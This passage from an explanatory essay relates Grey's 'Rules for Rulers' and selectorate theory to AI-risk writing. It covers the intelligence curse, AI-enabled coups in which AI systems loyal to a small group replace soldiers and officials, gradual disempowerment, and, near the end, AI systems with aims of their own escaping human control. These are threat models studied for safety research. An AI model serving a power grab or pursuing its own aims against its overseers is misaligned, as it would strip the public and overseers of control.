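The Decoherency post calls the video well worth watching but disputes parts of it. One objection is that the amount of treasure isn't fixed, because a ruler who spends money on opening a gold mine ends up with more to give supporters. Grey would agree, since he says democratic leaders build universities to increase their revenue. But this means the narrator goes too far when he tells dictators that "every bit of treasure spent on citizens is treasure not spent on loyalty".

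The narrator's claim holds best for spending that won't bring a return before the ruler is next challenged. In the earlier example, a ruler who lives on labour taxes gains 13 from schools that cost 5, but only if he is still in office when the pupils start work, and a rival can offer the generals the 5 immediately. A dictator who feels safe for the next 20 years has much more reason to build the schools. The gold mine is a counterexample, because it makes the ruler richer without anyone having to be educated or healthy.

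The blogger's more serious complaint is that Grey treats all power as a hierarchy, when much of it runs through networks of peers. Not everyone wants to move up, and someone may put up with a bad boss because they like their colleagues. Grey does mention a social and financial web among the keys, but only as something a rival can exploit. The objection also applies to the part of the theory he left out. A ruler with a huge selectorate can easily replace any one general, but if ten generals trust one another enough to act together, the large selectorate helps him much less.

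On voters, the blogger cites Brexit and the Republicans who stayed loyal to Donald Trump while getting, in the blogger's view, essentially nothing back. The Trump example is weak, since by 2019 those voters had tax cuts and conservative judges. Brexit is a better example, because many people voted for it despite warnings that it would make them poorer. Sovereignty could count as a reward, but if anything a voter wants counts, the claim that rulers buy support with rewards can never be wrong.

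Others make the same point about motives more briefly. In *Three Rules for Rulers*, Mark Pack, a British Liberal Democrat, recommends the video as a starting point but adds that people respond to more than money and force. *Machiavelli's Revenge*, an episode of the podcast The Philosopher's Guide to the Apocalypse, accepts Grey's general thesis but finds that it lacks nuance. The academic model partly accounts for other motives, because supporters differ in their personal attachment to a leader, and leaders try to keep those who are attached to them. The three rules leave this out too.

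*Additional Information to Rules for Rulers Video* (2025), a blog post by a writer who often cites Grey, criticises how he describes stability. Grey says the most ruthless dictatorships and the most developed democracies are stable, with a valley of revolution between them. The post argues that viewers will think the valley is small and holds only a few countries. The theory gives this criticism some support. In their 2022 talk, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith described everything below a fairly high level of W (the size of the winning coalition) as the world of coups and revolutions. That includes countries where a dictator with few supporters and a large selectorate may last for decades.

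Grey expected people to call the video cynical, and he rejected the word. In the *Cortex* episode he said he wasn't denying that good politicians exist. He wanted people to think less about the ruler's character and more about the structure beneath the ruler, because even someone who wants power for good reasons has to work within it. He had found the idea useful as a physics teacher, when he worked out what his managers needed to see and otherwise kept quiet in meetings. *The Dictator's Handbook* offers much the same defence, which is reasonable but doesn't show whether the video has the structure right.

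The historian Bret Devereaux gives a different explanation of why people obey a king in ACOUP's *Miscellanea* (2022), a blog post about a computer game set in medieval courts. He isn't replying to Grey, and he too tells his students that no one rules alone. But he thinks people obey a king mostly because they regard him as the legitimate ruler, much as they would leave a room if a firefighter in uniform told them to. Kings had to earn that legitimacy by visibly doing the job, which included long days of settling land disputes between their vassals. Hugh of Lusignan, an eleventh-century French lord, renounced most of his loyalty to the Duke of Aquitaine after failing to get what he thought was justice at the duke's court.

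Some of this fits the video. Hugh wanted castles, which are a form of treasure. Devereaux's kings also spent heavily on gifts to supporters, and those who economised got a reputation as misers. But kings spent heavily on display too, which is hard to explain if the keys care only about their own share. His account also weakens Bueno de Mesquita's argument about staged elections, because kings held expensive coronations even though everyone knew the outcome in advance.

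## How do writers on AI risk use the rules?

Writers on AI risk make two different arguments about rulers who stop needing their people. In one, AI provides the money that used to come from taxpayers, much as oil does. In the other, AI does the work of the soldiers and officials every ruler has needed until now, so the rule that no one rules alone no longer holds. A ruler can stop needing taxpayers and still need soldiers and officials. The Saudi royal family, for example, lives largely on oil but still needs officers who will obey it.

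### AI as a new kind of oil

Drago and Laine (2025) make the first argument at length in *The Intelligence Curse*. They are concerned with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as a highly autonomous system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. They expect firms to stop hiring junior staff first, because AI does the same work for much less, and then to automate one layer of management after another until only the top executives remain. No one has to plan this, since firms that keep paying people lose business to firms that don't. In the end, those with money can buy AI labour instead of hiring people, and people who own no capital have little left to sell.

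Drago and Laine argue that governments and companies look after ordinary people because people bring in money and can affect who stays in power, by voting or threatening revolt. Their argument is mostly about money. A state that taxes work gains from schools, and a company short of skilled staff gains from offering high salaries, free meals and a laundry service. Once AI brings in the revenue, these investments stop paying for themselves. They call this loss of incentive the intelligence curse. They compare AGI with oil because it takes huge amounts of capital to develop, a few companies and states are likely to control it, and those who live on the income won't need to raise revenue from the public.

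Drago and Laine dispute the common reply that some jobs are safe because people will always want a human to do them. Most parents would rather have a human teacher, for example, but somebody has to fund the school. They argue that neither the state nor parents without wages will have both the money and a reason to spend it. Companies would need ordinary customers for a while, but they could increasingly sell land, energy, computing power and robots to one another.

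Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022, corporate taxes made up 11.5% of the revenue of the average member of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries. By their figures, oil supplies about 30% of state revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia, and mining supplies about a third in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. They say the curse is taking hold if AI companies come to supply shares like these. In the schools example, a ruler broke even when labour taxes supplied 25 of every 100, which is the most they could supply if AI companies supplied 75, as oil does in Saudi Arabia.

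### Why they expect AI to be worse than oil

An oil state can neglect most of its people, but it still needs some of them to run the oil industry, the army and the civil service. Drago and Laine expect AI and robots to take over all of this work and to keep getting better at it. Unlike AI income, oil income also ends eventually, because the oil runs out or loses its market, and this gives its owners a reason to develop other industries. Saudi Arabia is trying to do this under a plan called Vision 2030. It has tried to reform its treatment of women at the same time, and Drago and Laine think this is no coincidence.

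But if Masi and Ricciuti are right that rulers shut out competitors because they expect the oil to run short, an income that never ends would remove one motive for repression.

Drago and Laine also expect the usual ways out of the resource curse to work less well. Norway escaped it through strong institutions, but few countries have institutions as strong. Other countries can develop industries that employ people, but they have much less reason to when AI can do that work too. Fear of revolt led Oman's rulers to provide welfare, but Drago and Laine argue against relying on it. The incentive to neglect people remains, and rulers can return to repression once the danger has passed. AI would also make revolt less dangerous to them, because the state could detect threats early and defend itself with cheap drones.

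To support this last reason, Drago and Laine cite Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), who warn equally in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* of a "despotic Leviathan", a state that uses AI to watch and control society, and an "absent Leviathan", a state that loses its legitimacy to private actors with powerful AI. Drago and Laine rely only on the first danger. They conclude that autocracies with such AI will succumb to the curse and that democracy is probably necessary to avoid it. Their remedies are to defend against AI catastrophes without centralising control, to spread AI that makes people more useful, and to strengthen democratic institutions.

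The record of oil states supports only part of this forecast. It gives more reason to expect a loss of political freedom than mass poverty. Drago and Laine know the record is mixed, since they quote Eibl and Hertog's comparison of Oman with Equatorial Guinea at length, yet they still write that rentier states have "no incentive to pay regular people".

Von Knebel (2026), in *Tearing at the Seams*, is closer to the oil evidence. He expects automation to weaken democracy, but thinks elites might still provide basic services, as the Gulf states do, to help them stay in power. He suggests that such autocracies could be the most stable, since they would have popular support.

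### AI in place of the keys

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, makes the second argument in its report *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Today even dictators rely on soldiers, civil servants and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. If AI systems loyal to one person or a small group could do all these jobs, that check would disappear. Forethought thinks this could happen in established democracies as well as in dictatorships. The argument assumes that AI becomes far more capable than it was in April 2025, and that leaders make it loyal to themselves despite pressure to build systems that follow the law.

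*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) puts the same idea in the language of selectorate theory. It argues that leaders with automated armies and bureaucracies could rely on a "much smaller coalition" of supporters.

In the theory's own terms, though, shrinking the coalition matters much less than eliminating it. In the earlier example, the treasury takes in 100 a year and the selectorate is 1,000. Cutting the coalition from ten supporters to one lowers the ruler's yearly bill only from about 10.1 to about 10.0, because a rival can still offer the whole 100 to the one person whose defection would matter. If nobody's defection matters, the rival has no one to bribe and the ruler doesn't have to pay anyone. So a dictator with ten generals gains very little by automating nine of them, but if he automates all ten, the model no longer applies.

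A ruler probably couldn't do without supporters entirely, because somebody has to supply the chips, run the data centres and update the software. Drago and Laine write that the "keys to power" might come to run entirely through land, capital, resources and control over AI. Grey's keys are people, whom a rival can bribe. A rival could also bribe the person who controls a data centre, and a president who rents the army's AI from a company depends on whoever runs that company.

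Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, imagines this dependence going so far that AI companies could do the equivalent of calling a national strike, by cutting off a country's access to systems it can't do without. The power to strike would then have passed from millions of workers to a few firms. He presents this as an unlikely extreme, but it fits a familiar pattern in selectorate theory, in which a tiny winning coalition expects the ruler to pay its members well.

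Several of Forethought's remedies would keep the number of essential people from falling. It recommends that governments buy military AI from several suppliers and that no single person direct enough of it to stage a coup. It also wants developers to share the strongest AI systems among several independent groups and to train AI systems to obey the law.

Some historical evidence supports the idea that rulers share power with the people who fight for them. Von Knebel notes that European countries passed most of their universal suffrage laws around major wars, when governments needed mass armies and had to offer something in return. Drago and Laine take an older example from McInnes and colleagues. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite of charioteers could afford the best weapons, and that elite dominated. Iron was plentiful enough to arm large numbers of infantry, and power and wealth then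 spread more widely. By the same logic, an army of drones would concentrate power again. Von Knebel finds much less support for the related idea that rulers grant democracy because they fear an armed public, since countries where more people own guns are not noticeably more democratic.

### Who cites the book and the video

Most of these papers took the idea from sources other than Grey's video. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), which argues that people could lose influence bit by bit without a sudden AI takeover, relies on the historical sociologist Charles Tilly. Tilly argued that states became more responsive because they needed their citizens' labour, taxes and military service.

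| Work | Where it gets the link between power and the people rulers need |
|---|---|
| *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* | A footnote to *The Logic of Political Survival* |
| Drago and Laine | Eibl and Hertog, who cite a 2009 paper by Bueno de Mesquita and Smith |
| *Gradual Disempowerment* | Charles Tilly on states' need for taxes and soldiers |
| Bullock and colleagues | Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson on the balance between state and society |
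| Von Knebel | Acemoglu and Robinson, and Carles Boix, on why elites accept democracy |

Neither Forethought's reference list nor von Knebel's includes anything by Bueno de Mesquita, though Forethought's does include books on coups and authoritarian rule by Naunihal Singh and Milan Svolik. The academic book appears in earlier research on dictatorship. *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* (2021) cites it for the point that governments buy off a narrow elite to prevent a coup. The newer literature has its own standard references. *PowerBench* (2026), which tests how far language models help users who want to shift power, surveys work on AI and the concentration of power. It cites Acemoglu and colleagues on how the powerful shape institutions to suit themselves.

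Drago and Laine have the least direct connection to the rules. They mention Bueno de Mesquita and Smith only in passages quoted from Eibl and Hertog, and they cite a history of Africa since 1940 for the claim that oil rulers build just enough to get the oil to port. The clearest trace of Grey is their sentence "Humans need not apply, and so humans will not get paid," which includes a link to YouTube. *Humans Need Not Apply* is the title of a 2014 video in which Grey argued that machines could do to human workers what engines did to horses.

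The popular versions are much more common in online forums. A long overview of selectorate theory on one forum recommends "The Rules for Rulers" to readers who want only the main points. On another, a user who predicted a grim future for humanity under AI refused to discuss it with people who hadn't watched the video. In a 2025 discussion of gradual disempowerment, a commenter used the argument about tax revenue in *The Dictator's Handbook* to explain why governments look after people at all. Elsewhere, a reader quoted Grey's lines about gold mines and called this the most worrying thing about AI.

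Forum commenters cite the popular versions more often than scholarly sources, while the papers do the reverse. The commenters also repeat Grey's emphasis on where a ruler's money comes from, and say much less about how many supporters the ruler needs and how easily the ruler can replace them. This matters because the strongest objection to the first argument concerns the number of supporters.

### Do people lose power when they stop paying taxes?

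Losing taxpayers doesn't by itself shrink the winning coalition. As long as votes count, an American president needs tens of millions of them, whether or not the voters have jobs. Pensioners, for example, pay little tax on work, yet Grey's narrator lists the elderly first among the blocs a democratic ruler should reward.

Fernando Borretti takes up the same example in the essay *When The Future Doesn't Need Us*. He thinks that if his fears don't come true, the most likely reason is that institutions keep going out of habit, which is how retired people remain the most powerful group in Western countries. But he thinks retired people are safe partly because the people with jobs and guns don't want chaos. If AI did those people's work, nobody could enforce the arrangement by refusing to cooperate.

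Borretti argues that a group has power if its members can coordinate and can either fight or withhold work that the state needs. People might therefore lose power without losing their jobs. If AI takes over factories, transport and war, many people may find work in care, teaching, hospitality or the arts, where customers want a human. But a strike by podcasters or personal chefs would not threaten any government. Services already make up about 80% of the French economy, and strikes can still paralyse the country because people drive the lorries and work in the docks. Borretti admits that this makes his theory hard to test, since democracies could look healthy until AI had replaced the last of those workers.

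It also isn't clear how much this kind of leverage contributed to democracy. *Democracy isn’t ready for the AI revolution*, an essay that raises many of the same worries as Borretti, suggests that industry gave citizens unusual power by bringing workers together in cities, where they could organise and strike. But it also says there is no single accepted theory of what caused democracy.

Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, has a more specific answer. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi for the *80,000 Hours Podcast*, recorded in December 2025, she said she didn't expect a country like the United States to take away the vote. In her scenario, small groups within the parties would use biased AI systems run by large technology companies to help choose candidates those companies approved of. Nobody would have a job, so candidates would compete to offer the best state handouts. Voters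 would accept this because they were getting richer, while a few oligarchs decided foreign policy, investment and what information people saw.

The book's popular terms fit this scenario better than the two numbers do. The interchangeables, who have a legal say, would still include every adult, but the influentials, who really choose the leader, would be a handful of people. Unlike Lenin's voters, voters in Hadshar's scenario could still throw out a candidate who offered too little, so they would keep some power over their incomes but over little else.

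This prediction differs from that of Drago and Laine, who expect many people to be unable to support themselves. Hadshar's fits better with the evidence on oil, which seems to do little harm in established democracies. But AI income alone doesn't explain how the parties and the press would come under such narrow control. Hadshar also notes that almost everyone stands to lose from extreme concentration of power, and that AI tools might make it easier for large numbers of people to organise against it.

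### Could the state tax or own the AI?

A government that loses income tax revenue could tax the companies that own AI, or own some of the AI itself, and share the proceeds among its citizens. People who favour this argue in online discussions that it wouldn't depend on anyone's kindness, because states collect taxes by force and a company owns its data centres only because courts and police uphold its claim. AI that reliably follows orders could help a general break the constitution, but it could also help a government enforce tax law.

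Drago and Laine agree that governments will tax AI companies. They doubt that the public will get the money, partly because states compete. A country that spends its AI revenue on a basic income, a regular payment to everyone, could fall behind one that spends it on more AI. Growth would reduce this disadvantage. A basic income that takes 20% of the economy today would take 2% if the economy grew tenfold, and few countries would fall far behind by spending that much. Carvalho, however, explores a scenario in which that growth doesn't happen.

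Carvalho also thinks elites would have no reason to support a basic income. In his view, owners and workers have always depended on each other, which helped sustain public education and other reforms. Once owners can do without workers, they have more to gain from undoing those reforms. But this argument is about what elites want, and in a working democracy they also need to win elections, so it succeeds only if something like Hadshar's scenario has already happened.

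Boix's work, which von Knebel uses, raises a further difficulty. Owners who can easily move their wealth abroad have less to fear from democracy, because a government that taxes them too heavily will drive them away. Owners of oil fields can't move them, so they have more reason to resist giving poorer people the vote. If AI wealth is mobile, states will find it hard to tax. If it sits in data centres and power stations, states can tax it more easily, but its owners will have more reason to fight democracy.

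### What if no human holds power?

Every example in *The Dictator's Handbook* ends with a person in charge. One participant in the 2025 forum discussion used this to argue that the book's reasoning can't show that humanity as a whole will lose control, only that a few people might end up with everything.

Some writers on AI risk expect even those few to lose out. David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, told Robert Wiblin on the *80,000 Hours Podcast* that humans could lose control over the future even if AI systems faithfully followed their operators' goals. He put the chance of losing much of what humanity values by 2100 at 70–80%. Daniel Kokotajlo, another guest on the podcast, told Luisa Rodriguez that whoever controls all the AIs "does not need humans". But he added that nobody gets to decide what those AIs value, because researchers don't yet know how to give them the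 intended values.

The rules can help explain how power might narrow to a few people, since every ruler prefers a smaller coalition, but they don't explain why even those few would lose power. Explaining that requires a separate argument, either about the aims of AI systems or about competition that forces people to hand over more and more decisions to AI. If AI systems did have aims of their own, a ruler who had replaced every general with them would again depend on supporters who could defect, and might have nothing they wanted in return for their support.
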